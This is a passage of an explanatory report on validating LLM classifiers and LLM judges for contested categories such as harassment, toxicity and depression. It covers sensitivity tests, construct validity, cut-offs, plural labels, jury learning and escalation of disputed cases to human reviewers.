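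Seven judges in four domains then graded the sentences, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that S was at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, meaning the judges changed their verdicts after about 5% of the edits that should have made no difference and only 32% of those that should have changed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R (0.561) and Llama 4 Scout the lowest (0.093). The judges detected a wider claim more often than a stronger one (38% against 26%), and they missed about four in five deletions of a hedge such as "may".

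Most of these judges are small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may be more sensitive. R may also be too low if a judge detects a change but its grading scale is too coarse to show it. The gap between 5% and 32% shows that the judges responded somewhat to overclaiming, but also that a high S guarantees little.

People have to choose the edits. In an earlier version of the procedure, an LLM checked whether each edit had strengthened the claim. It rejected all 12 of the confirmed strengthening edits it was given, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant. Keeping this check would have limited the test to edits that a model could already recognize as strengthening.

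The paired test therefore needs cases where people agree that the right answer changes. Even a contested category has some, such as when someone adds a death threat to an ordinary message. The test can show that a classifier misses the undisputed core of a category, but not where the disputed boundary should go.

### Comparing several traits by several methods

A classifier can respond to all the right changes even if it measures something broader than its label. A model's "depression" score might rise as much when a patient describes panic attacks as when the patient describes hopelessness. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed detecting this problem by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods. Convergent validity, in their terms, requires measures of the same trait to correlate even when the methods differ. Discriminant validity requires that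 correlation to be higher than the correlations between different traits, including those measured by the same method.

The figures in this table are invented. They show the correlations that might result if an AI system and a group of clinicians each rated the same patients for depression and anxiety. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | AI depression | AI anxiety | Clinician depression | Clinician anxiety |
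|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI depression | (0.98) | | | |
| AI anxiety | 0.81 | (0.98) | | |
| Clinician depression | 0.46 | 0.41 | (0.75) | |
| Clinician anxiety | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.50 | (0.75) |

The AI's depression score is almost perfectly repeatable. Its correlation with the clinicians' depression rating is 0.46, which looks respectable on its own, but its correlation with the AI's own anxiety score is 0.81. It also correlates almost as strongly with the clinicians' anxiety rating as with their depression rating. Most likely, both AI scores reflect a single estimate of how distressed the patient is in general.

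The clinicians' random errors explain only a small part of this. Dividing 0.46 by √(0.98 × 0.75), as classical test theory suggests, raises it to about 0.54, well below 0.81. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so we should expect some correlation between the two scores, but the correlation between the clinicians' ratings is only 0.50.

If the AI's depression score had instead correlated 0.70 with the clinicians' depression rating and 0.45 with its own anxiety score, it would have passed this part of the comparison. That would show that the model distinguishes depression from anxiety much as clinicians do, but not that depression is a distinct disorder, because the model and the clinicians may both have learned the distinction from the DSM. The two methods also need separate evidence, so a high correlation between them means little in "mirror" evaluations, where the model reads the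 same interview that produced the clinical rating.

### A highly repeatable score that failed validation

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, made a similar comparison with real data. They used 348 responses to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI, each containing a written submission and survey answers. An LLM, Qwen3.5, scored each text from 0 to 5 on three topics that the survey also covered: concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of being able to explain an AI system's decisions. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations of at least 0.994.

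Before using such scores in place of survey answers, the researchers propose asking four questions:

1. Do the score and the measure used to check it refer to the same quantity?
2. Does the score agree with that measure, and agree with it more than with measures of related constructs?
3. Do the differences between the two follow a pattern, such as one group always scoring higher?
4. Do the relations that theory predicts hold across groups and methods of analysis?

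The correlations between the LLM's scores and the survey answers were very low.

| LLM score | Survey: safety | Survey: rights | Survey: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rights | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Explanation | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The safety score was almost unrelated to how concerned people said they were about safety. The rights score did a little better, but it tracked the survey answers about explanation nearly as well as those about rights.

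This is partly because the LLM's prompt asked whether a text talked about safety risks, whereas the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. How much a respondent writes about a risk doesn't always reflect how much it worries them. A company, for example, can write pages about a risk that hardly worries it. The differences also varied with the type of respondent. On a standardised scale, business associations scored 1.0 higher in their texts than in the survey, while public authorities scored 0.7 lower.

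On the fourth question, respondents who reported high concern about safety also thought explanation was more important, whether or not their text and survey scores matched. This only weakly supports the LLM, because both concern and importance were measured by the survey.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't regard the survey as the truth, since the wording of a question affects how people answer it. Their study shows that the LLM's score cannot replace the survey answers, but the score may measure how much each organisation emphasised a topic in public, which is also worth knowing. Testing this would require comparing the score with a separate measure of emphasis, such as the share of each text that discusses the topic.

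Patterned errors can also create false findings. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes research by Ashwin and colleagues in which four LLMs coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 codes, the errors varied with characteristics of the people interviewed. For low educational ambition, the errors alone were large enough to produce group differences absent from the interviews. A smaller model trained on the human codes had this problem with only one code, so task difficulty does not explain it.

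### Predicting what happens next

Outcomes can expose an error that a model and its human raters share. In a study by Matz and colleagues, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored how attracted the daters were. The researchers knew which pairs had later exchanged contact details. The model's scores correlated with the humans' at between 0.21 and 0.35, but both correlated with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both apparently took negative wording as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. Exchanging contact details is an imperfect sign of attraction, since some people do it out of politeness, but it did not depend on anyone's reading of the transcript.

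The outcome used to test a label must play no part in assigning it. For example, a schizophrenia diagnosis requires at least six months of illness, so a fair test of whether it predicts further illness would compare people who have been ill for equally long.

A label should also add to what simpler measures already predict. Suppose an AI system labels 300 of 1,000 employees as depressed, and 29% of them take long sick leave in the following year, compared with 10% of the others. The label seems to predict sick leave well until researchers separate employees by whether they took long sick leave in the year before the labelling.

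| Long sick leave last year | Labelled depressed | Not labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| No | 8 of 100 (8%) | 52 of 650 (8%) |
| All employees | 88 of 300 (29%) | 72 of 700 (10%) |

Once the researchers know last year's sick leave, the label doesn't help them predict next year's. The label looked predictive because the system mostly labelled people who had already been on leave. It would have improved the prediction if, among employees with previous leave, 60% of the labelled ones had taken leave again, compared with 40% of the unlabelled ones.

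Even a label that adds information may predict the outcome for a reason other than the construct. A depression label might predict leave, for example, because it picks out employees who are caring for a sick parent. Acting on a label can also change the outcome. An employee who learns that a program labeled them depressed may take leave because of it, and a banned user cannot post anything further that would show the label was wrong. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the labels secret until the outcome is known, but that would be indefensible if a label suggested that someone was suicidal.

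This test is of little use for purely moral labels. Later events can confirm a prediction that an act will cause outrage or injury, but they can't confirm that the act was wrong. Failing to add any prediction is therefore a serious fault in a label meant to guide treatment, but not a fault in one meant only to express a judgement.

### Moving the cut-off

Many labels come from applying a cut-off to a score, so a classifier can order cases well and still divide them in an arbitrary place. To test the cut-off, researchers can compare an important outcome, such as the ability to work, in people just above and just below it, then see what would change if the line moved. Taxometric studies instead look for separate groups in the pattern of symptoms.

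The table gives two invented patterns for a questionnaire with a cut-off of 10.

| Score | Unable to work, pattern A | Unable to work, pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16% | 12% |
| 9 | 18% | 13% |
| 10 | 20% | 29% |
| 11 | 22% | 30% |

In pattern A, lowering the cut-off to 9 would add people who are almost as likely to be unable to work as those who score 10. A clinic may still use 10 for practical reasons, but nothing in these figures suggests that an illness begins there. In pattern B, people just above the cut-off are more than twice as likely to be unable to work as those just below it, so something important seems to change there.

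The clinic itself might have caused pattern B. If doctors write sick notes for everyone who scores 10 or more, the notes could produce the jump. Researchers would need results from before the clinic adopted the cut-off, or from a clinic that uses a different one. A real jump would support drawing the line at 10, but it wouldn't explain why the line falls there.

An LLM's scores may be too coarse or unstable for this test. Every judge in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* used at least seven different grades, but the grades clustered on so few values that some judges had only two usable cut-offs or slightly more, and none had more than nine. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest construct sensitivity, was also the least repeatable, giving the same item the same grade only 41% of the time at temperature zero. Comparing cases one point either side of a cut-off would make little sense with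 such a judge.

Cut-offs also affect the paired test. A judge with a very sensitive cut-off changes its verdict after more edits of every kind, including those that should make no difference. Comparing two judges' R at their default settings can therefore favour the worse one, which is why Chen and colleagues held S at a similar level for all judges.

### Breaking the construct into parts

Pita proposes a way to check whether a model reaches its label the way the definition requires. The researcher splits the construct into yes-or-no questions. The model answers each one separately and quotes the words that support its answer, and a stated rule combines the answers into a label.

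Pita's example is "care", one of the categories in moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The model has to answer three questions:

- Does the text refer to suffering or vulnerability?
- Is the welfare of a sentient being at stake, as opposed to, say, disgust or conflict?
- Does the writer take a moral stance on the suffering?

A clinical report of an injury would get a "yes" to the first two questions and a "no" to the third. If a model labeled this report "care" when given the whole definition at once, the separate answers would suggest that the mention of an injury had been enough for that label.

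Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, tried the method on "authority", another category from the same theory. LLMs have had particular trouble with it. In one earlier study, adding worked examples to the prompt changed a model from using the label 96% more often than humans to using it 38% less often. Pita's rule applies the label if either of these conditions holds:

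1. The text refers to an authority or to the social order, and it also takes a stance on obedience or judges how someone in power behaves.
2. The text takes a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values.

The test used 748 Reddit comments that other LLMs had translated into European Portuguese. Each model labelled them twice, once with the whole definition in a single prompt and once by answering the separate questions. Pita compared both sets of labels with human labels using F1, which is high only when a model finds most of the positive cases and is usually right when it calls a case positive. The "recovery gap" is the difference between the two F1 scores.

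| Model | Whole definition | Separate questions and rule | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, 9 billion parameters | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

When given the whole definition, AMALIA, a publicly funded Portuguese model, agreed with the human labels almost as well as models eight to thirteen times its size. When given the separate questions, its score fell by half. Pita concludes that about half of its performance came from surface cues, such as angry language near a politician's name. A review of its errors supports this. AMALIA applied the authority label to 46 comments where the human annotators had unanimously found no authority, and a panel of LLM readers attributed 36 of these errors to such cues. But the readers agreed on only 63% of the cases before a third reading settled their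 differences.

Another possible explanation is that AMALIA is bad at answering the separate questions. The gap would then show a weakness in following Pita's procedure and would not reveal how the model had reached its original labels. AMALIA detected an authority or the social order in only 18% of the comments in the main test, although the human labels put about half of all the comments in the category. Pita had also refined the questions over seven rounds against the human labels of the English dataset that the comments came from, which may have favoured the larger models used in that work.

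A small gap is also limited evidence. GPT-OSS can reach nearly the same agreement through the parts of the theory, but as Pita points out, this does not prove that it uses those parts when it receives the whole definition.

The method does not test the theory that supplies the parts. Pita accepts that a mistaken theory would lead to a valid measure of the wrong construct. For example, the DSM's definition of major depression is already a set of parts joined by a stated rule, which requires at least five of nine symptoms. A program could apply that rule perfectly, quoting the patient's words for each symptom, without giving psychiatrists any better reason to require five.

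### Rebuilding the text from its label

Researchers often have no outcome, second method or agreed cases to work with. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve staff working paper, proposes a test for this situation in which the LLM tries to reconstruct a text from its label:

1. The LLM labels a text, for example as "negative".
2. It writes many new texts from this label and a broad description of the original's subject, style and length.
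3. A second model measures how similar the new texts are in meaning to the original.
4. The researcher rejects the label if the similarity is unusually low compared with the similarity among texts that the LLM wrote from the same label.

The method has two preliminary checks. First, the LLM must recover the right label from the texts it has written, and Hansen requires it to do so for at least 90% of them. Second, texts written from different labels must differ enough in meaning.

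The checks can expose a scale that is too fine for the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the sentiment of five financial passages as positive, neutral or negative, and all five labels passed. When Hansen added "mostly positive" and "mostly negative", the model labelled two passages "mostly negative" but recovered that label from its own texts only 5–7% of the time. The method also rejected a false claim that a bank's filing discussed investments, but it rejected a correct claim that a passage discussed new technology too.

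Hansen then applied the method to sentences from financial news. The LLM's labels passed for 82% of the sentences on which the human annotators had all agreed, and for 68% of those on which they had agreed less. They matched the human labels for 92% of the first group and 65% of the second. Hansen argues that some of the mismatches were human errors, such as calling news "neutral" when it could affect a company's share price. This is plausible for some sentences, but the reconstruction test cannot establish it because the test's accuracy is unknown.

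The main weakness of the reconstruction test is that an LLM can make matching mistakes when it labels and when it writes. If it swaps positive and negative in both tasks, the reconstruction will look successful. Hansen considers this very unlikely, but it seems more likely for a contested category, because the same model labels and writes using the same concept. Suppose a model treats "abusive" as meaning "contains swearing". It will label a post that quotes an obscene insult as abusive, fill the abusive posts it writes with swearing, and easily recover the label from them, so it could pass every stage with the wrong construct.

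The result also depends on how the researcher words the request for new texts and on which model measures similarity. Two of the five passages passed by less than 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical, so small choices could change the outcome. Some LLMs may refuse to write hate speech even if they can recognise it. The method therefore seems most useful for finding labels that a model cannot use coherently, and much less useful for showing that the model's concept matches the one people intended.

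### An evaluation plan for "harassment"

A poor result on any of these tests could come from a bad classifier or a bad category. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) divides text classification into three stages: deciding what a category covers, turning that decision into a procedure, and drawing conclusions from the labels. Evaluators can test each stage separately to find out which one failed.

Suppose a messaging service wants to label harassment so that fewer people leave because of unwanted contact. It could proceed as follows.

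1. **Write down the purpose and the definition.** Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, provide 45 questions for planning an evaluation with an LLM judge, including whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all, what the criteria miss and whose values they embed. The service decides that a conversation is harassment if someone threatens the recipient, or keeps writing after the recipient has asked them to stop. It records that this leaves out a single cruel insult.
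2. **Test whether the model follows the definition.** The service runs the model repeatedly, rewords the prompt, and measures S and R on pairs of conversations for which reviewers agree about the effect of each edit. It also asks the model separately about threats and requests to stop, with quotations. Failures here usually point to the classifier, unless reviewers also find the definition unclear.
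3. **Compare harassment with a neighbouring construct.** Recipients rate how threatening or unwanted a conversation was, and how rude it was. The model's harassment score should follow the first rating more closely than the second, and more closely than it follows the model's own rudeness score.
4. **Check the labels against an outcome.** Reviewers carefully apply the definition to 2,000 conversations, and the model labels the same ones. The service acts on these labels only where someone may be in danger, analyses those cases separately, and records which of the other recipients leave within two months.

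The reviewers' labels make it possible to separate the two kinds of fault, because they show how well the definition works when people apply it properly. In this table, "predict" means that the labels predict better than just counting the messages each recipient received.

| Do the model's labels predict leaving? | Do the reviewers' labels predict leaving? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The classifier is applying a useful definition badly |
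| No | No | The definition does not serve its purpose, or leaving is a poor measure of harm |
| Yes | No | The model may have picked up something important that the definition omits |
| Yes | Yes | This test has found no fault in either |

Suppose the reviewers label 200 conversations as harassment, and 24% of the recipients leave the service, compared with 8% in other conversations. The model labels 300, and the corresponding figures are 13% and 9%. If the number of messages does not explain the difference, the definition seems useful and the model probably applies it poorly. The paired test might show why. If R is high for threats but low when the request to stop came 50 messages earlier, the service could have the model search for such requests first.

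The service can then test its cut-off of one message after a request to stop. Of the 200 recipients, 50 received exactly one such message and no threat, and five of them left (10%). Another 90 received two or more, and 25 of them left (28%). Recipients of a single further message are hardly more likely to leave than anyone else, so the service might raise the cut-off to two messages, after checking the result on more than 50 people. This would correct a fault in the category that would be present even if a model followed the original definition perfectly.

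People may still object to the category for reasons these figures do not address. If a councillor tells a constituent to stop writing about a closed hospital and the constituent writes twice more, this is harassment under the definition. The service can count how often such cases occur and how many councillors leave, but it still has to decide whether officials should be able to silence constituents in this way.

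## Evaluation when more than one label is defensible

Suppose the messaging service asks reviewers whether the constituent harassed the councillor, without giving them a rule that settles it. Some will answer yes, some no, and some will think either answer is reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call it "rating indeterminacy" when more than one label is defensible for the same case. They show that asking raters to pick a single label can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong LLM judge.

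### What a forced choice leaves out

Guerdan and colleagues ask raters to select every label that could reasonably apply, instead of taking the majority's choice as the reference label. Raters can then answer a yes-or-no question with "yes", "no" or "both".

In an invented example, 100 people assess whether a post calling a mayor "a clown" is toxic, and two LLM judges assess it 100 times each.

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Choose "toxic" when forced |
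|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Judge A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Judge B | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30 |

The people who accept both labels all pick "not toxic" when they have to choose one, perhaps because they are reluctant to accuse anyone. Judge A picks "toxic" in the same situation. A forced choice therefore makes Judge B look perfect and Judge A look wrong, although Judge A accepts each label exactly as often as people do.

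The measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend compares how often people and the judge accept each label, then adds up the squared differences. If people accept "toxic" for a post 60% of the time and "not toxic" 70% of the time, and Judge A does the same, Judge A's error is 0. If Judge B accepts "toxic" 30% of the time and "not toxic" 70% of the time, its error is (0.30 − 0.60)² + (0.70 − 0.70)², or 0.09. A platform that hides any post which at least half of people would accept as toxic would correctly hide this one if it used Judge A, but would wrongly leave it up if it used Judge B.

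Collecting more forced choices would not reveal the problem, because people and Judge B would keep producing the same 30–70 split. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can show which labels people would accept only if the task tells raters what to do when several labels fit. One way to do this is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

They tested eight commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, fluency and factual consistency. For each measure of agreement, they took the judge that scored best and checked how well it filtered unwanted text and estimated how common a property was. Measures based on majority labels, such as kappa, often ranked a poor judge first. Comparing the full spread of forced choices worked better, and the recommended measure worked best.

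On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when only one label could be chosen. When the comparison allowed for people who would accept both labels, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

The datasets contained only people's forced choices, however, so the researchers had to simulate which people would have accepted both labels. The exact rankings depend on the assumptions in that simulation, and all eight models are now old. The evidence that judges differ in how they handle doubtful cases is firmer, because it comes from the models' real answers. On the fluency task, the estimated chance that a judge that chose the negative label would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. People cannot resemble all of these judges, so evaluations based on forced choices will mismeasure some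 of them.

Asking for every reasonable label makes it clear that someone must decide what to do when two labels fit, and it leaves that decision to whoever uses the judge. It does less to clarify what "reasonable" means. A rater who thinks every view deserves consideration will accept more labels than one who doesn't, even if both would make the same decision about the post.

### Keeping the distribution of labels

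Evaluators can also keep all the answers people gave. Several people label each item, the dataset records the share who chose each label, and developers train a model to predict those shares. A common way to score the predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match:

divergence = sum over labels of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of people who chose a label and q is the share the model predicted. Suppose 60% of people call a post toxic. One model predicts 90%, for a divergence of 0.31, and another predicts 45%, for a divergence of 0.05. Comparing majority labels would count the first model as right and the second as wrong, although the second model's prediction was much closer to the actual share.

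Correlation with human labels can also mislead. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research by Elangovan and colleagues in which the correlation between automatic and human ratings could look artificially high when people were very uncertain.

A distribution shows that removing the post overrides 40% of the raters, but not who they are. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that a designer usually needs to know who disagrees and why, and that a percentage provides neither. A percentage also gives every rater the same weight, so whoever recruited the raters has influenced the result. If the raters had to pick one label, the 60% may include people who would have accepted either.

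### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues make the choice of raters explicit. Their method, jury learning, works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, using the text, that person's earlier ratings and the groups they belong to.
2. The operator fills the seats of a jury, usually 12, by specifying who should sit in them. A forum might choose six women and six men, or reserve four seats for members of the group under discussion.
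3. The software draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median result, along with how often the juries reached a different verdict.

The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

Five people rated each of the dataset's 107,620 comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. A model that predicted each person's rating was off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one answer for everyone. For Black annotators, the errors were 0.65 and 1.12. A version of the model given only people's groups was off by 0.81, so people's ratings depended on much more than their race, gender or politics.

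Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 content moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of them. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original annotators. The juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments, which tended to be ones that had divided the annotators. The jury model also predicted the original annotators' average ratings better than the ordinary classifier did, so some of the changed verdicts probably came from the better model rather than the choice of jurors.

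Gordon and colleagues recommend that an organisation publish the composition of its jury. People could then object to the selection, much as American lawyers can object when the other side removes a juror on impermissible grounds. But operators can only choose among the groups that the dataset records. The jurors are also only predictions of how real people would judge the comment. Those people have never read it and cannot change each other's minds by discussing it.

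A jury can also make a company's decision look more democratic than it is. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms might use juries to avoid blame, and that selecting racist jurors would produce a racist classifier.

### Replacing the category with a scale

Some researchers avoid the yes-or-no label by placing cases on a scale. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Chris Kennedy and colleagues had annotators answer several questions about each comment, such as whether it insulted or dehumanised people. They combined the answers into one score with Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no questions, the model is

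ln(chance of "yes" / chance of "no") = hatefulness of the comment − threshold of the question − reluctance of the annotator

Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1 and the question about insults has a threshold of −1. An annotator with the average reluctance of 0 will answer "yes" about 88% of the time, because 1 − (−1) − 0 is 2. An annotator with a reluctance of 2 will answer "yes" 50% of the time. If a question about calls for violence has a threshold of 3, the average annotator will answer "yes" only 12% of the time. The method estimates hatefulness, thresholds and reluctance from everyone's answers.

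A scale shows degrees of hatefulness and makes the cut-off a separate decision that people can see and dispute. But it hides the choice of questions and the assumption that all hateful comments belong on a single line. It will rank a dehumanising joke against an angry threat even though people may reasonably disagree about which is worse.

The correction for reluctance contains a value judgement too. It sensibly prevents a comment from scoring higher just because strict annotators happened to rate it. But suppose Muslim annotators answer "yes" more often because they recognise insults that others miss. The model would treat this knowledge as low reluctance and adjust for it, so a "yes" from them would raise a comment's score less than a "yes" from other annotators.

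### How language models handle questions without consensus

Relying on an LLM to learn where people disagree is risky for an operator, because Radharapu and colleagues found that LLM judges tend to take sides. The table shows how often each model was neutral on their 100 debate topics, such as whether protecting immigrants who arrived as children is good for America. A model counted as neutral if it answered "debatable", declared a tie or gave both sides the same score.

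| Model | Answering directly | Comparing two arguments | Scoring each argument separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 26% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

Even the high figures in the first column depended on the prompt. GPT-4o often picked a side when "debatable" was not an option. Some of the low figures exaggerate the models' partiality, because when a model scored two arguments separately, any difference in score counted as taking a side. The average gap across the whole benchmark was only about 1.1 points out of ten.

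The pattern also varied by subject. Given two possible explanations for the events in a very short story, Claude called the choice debatable 17% of the time but gave the explanations equal scores 82% of the time. A model's neutrality in conversation is therefore a poor guide to its behavior as a judge.

For some questions, the researchers could compare the models' answers with those of many people, who split nearly evenly. The model judges that most consistently chose one side were furthest from that split. This is almost inevitable, because a judge that always gives the same answer cannot reproduce a disagreement. On such questions, high reliability across runs can be a sign that the judge has discarded information.

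Radharapu and colleagues accept that neutrality is not always the right answer. Countries disagree about whether drinking alcohol should be legal, but a developer may still want a model to take a definite position in a particular country. People can also dispute whether a question is open. The benchmark includes the question of whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, which many people on both sides consider settled.

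### Sending disputed cases to people

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) use disagreement between LLM moderators to decide which comments need human review. They ran GPT-5.4 Nano as five moderators, each instructed to focus on a different concern: harm prevention, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each moderator decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification. The researchers then measured whether at least four of the five agreed and how similar the justifications were in meaning.

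The test used 1,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The last column of the table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much human annotators disagreed about each group of comments.

| Verdicts of the five moderators | Justifications | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least four agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
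| Fewer than four agree | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Fewer than four agree | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most when the AI moderators gave similar justifications but reached different verdicts. Wawer and Chudziak see this as a possible sign of conflicting values. When the moderators agreed on a verdict, people disagreed more if the justifications were also similar. With only 41 such comments, this may be chance, but it is a reason not to treat matching justifications as extra proof that a verdict is safe.

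The aim was to find the quarter of comments that had divided people most. The method had an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for using the votes alone and 0.51 for using only the similarity of the justifications. Sending every comment to a person would score 0.40, so the method helped only moderately. Two other models gave similar results. The advantage disappeared when all five moderators had the same instructions, which suggests that it came from the different perspectives rather than from repeated sampling.

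Fewer than four moderators agreed on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so a platform that sent all of these to people would automate very little. If it sent only the 127 in the last row, it would miss at least 123 of the roughly 250 most disputed comments.

The method also cannot explain why people disagree. One commenter complained that "these people" were "destroying everything we built". The moderators concerned with harm and community norms wanted to remove the comment, while those concerned with free expression and the law wanted to keep it. They might have agreed if they had known who "these people" were, even though the split looks like a conflict of values. Wawer and Chudziak add that a model's justification may rationalise a verdict it reached in some other way.

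No professional moderators took part, so the study does not show that people would decide the escalated cases better. A platform would also need several people to review each case, because a single reviewer would again give a disputed comment only one label. Most comments in the Reddit records received only one opinion.

### Decisions, costs and prejudice

A court has to convict or acquit, an insurer has to pay or refuse, and a platform has to leave a post up or take it down. They can still keep a record of disagreement until they decide, and then apply a stated rule. Criminal courts do this when they acquit a defendant because of reasonable doubt, without having to find the defendant innocent. A platform could hide a post if 60% of raters accept the label "toxic", but ban its writer only if 90% do. An insurer could pay for treatment when qualified clinicians disagree about the diagnosis.

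These rules always favour someone, and the insurer's other customers would pay for its generosity. But stating the rule lets people argue about who should benefit from doubt. None of these studies tested plural labels in a court, an insurance company or a working platform, so the case for them rests more on reasoning than on evidence that they work in practice.

Collecting plural labels can take more work, though sometimes not much more. Guerdan and colleagues point out that asking an LLM judge for every reasonable label takes no more calls than asking for one. For a yes-or-no question, it may save human raters the effort of choosing. An evaluator who already has forced choices can collect both kinds of answer for 100 items and estimate the rest, which worked almost as well in their simulations. The larger burden is recruiting more raters, because one to three per item are too few to measure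 disagreement. Jury learning also requires annotators to disclose personal details that could leak.

How predictable plural labels are depends on the method. A published cut-off applied to a distribution is as predictable as any other rule. A jury that changes with the subject of each post is harder to predict, and a decision by human reviewers is harder still. For posts that most people find clear, users probably gain more from a uniform rule. Escalation makes more sense for disputed posts, where a uniform rule would give certainty but would ignore a reasonable objection.

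Some disagreement is error or prejudice. If ten of 100 annotators misread a sarcastic post, recording a 90–10 split treats their mistake as a point of view. Reviewing disagreements can remove many such errors, as it did for the annotators of ToxiREX. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, raters' errors affected the ranking of judges less than forced choices did, but when the errors mostly went in one direction, they badly distorted estimates of how common a label was.

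Prejudice is harder to remove, because a prejudiced annotator may understand the post and still stand by the label. No statistic in these studies distinguishes such a person from a principled dissenter. An operator has to decide which views to exclude, give reasons, and accept that critics may call the exclusion itself prejudiced. Majority voting does not avoid this problem, because the majority may be prejudiced.

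### What an honest report would state

Anyone who uses a classifier for a contested category can publish the choices behind it. The messaging service might write something like the following, in which the figures for the disputed cases are invented for illustration.

| Item | What the service could write |
|---|---|
| Definition and author | Harassment means a threat, or two or more messages after a request to stop. Our safety team wrote this definition. It does not cover a single cruel insult. |
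| Reason for the cut-off | Of people who received one message after asking the sender to stop, 10% left the service, compared with 28% of those who received more. The first figure comes from only 50 people. |
| Disputed cases | Three reviewers checked 2,000 conversations. After correcting mistakes, they still disagreed about 120 of them, including 90 of the 200 that the classifier labelled harassment. |
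| Appeal | A person who has not seen the classifier's label will review the conversation. You can also object to the definition itself. |
| Next review | We will reconsider the definition and the cut-off within a year, or sooner if more than a fifth of appeals succeed. |

Naming the definition's author shows people who can change it. An operator that gave an LLM only the word "harassment" could not honestly complete this line, because nobody wrote the definition that the model applies. If the operator used a jury, this line should also give its composition. As Gordon and colleagues insist, the organisation remains responsible for the decisions, whoever supplied the labels.

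When explaining the cut-off, evaluators should state whether it rests on evidence, convention or convenience. "We needed a number and chose two" would be an acceptable reason for some purposes, and more useful to a critic than no explanation.

Reporting only the overall share of disputed cases can mislead. The reviewers disagreed on 6% of all conversations, but on 45% of those that the classifier labelled harassment. A sender who faces a ban needs the second figure. The service could also tell that sender whether reviewers had disagreed on similar conversations.

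An appeal is a better check if the reviewer doesn't know what the classifier decided, since that might influence the verdict. The service should count successful appeals, but a low number wouldn't prove the labels right, because many people never appeal. Letting people object to the definition matters most to someone like the constituent, whose messages clearly meet it. A reviewer who could only check whether the classifier had followed the definition would have to reject the constituent's appeal.

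By the review date, employers or researchers may have started to use the service's harassment labels. The reviewers should find out who is using the labels and tell those users when the definition changes.
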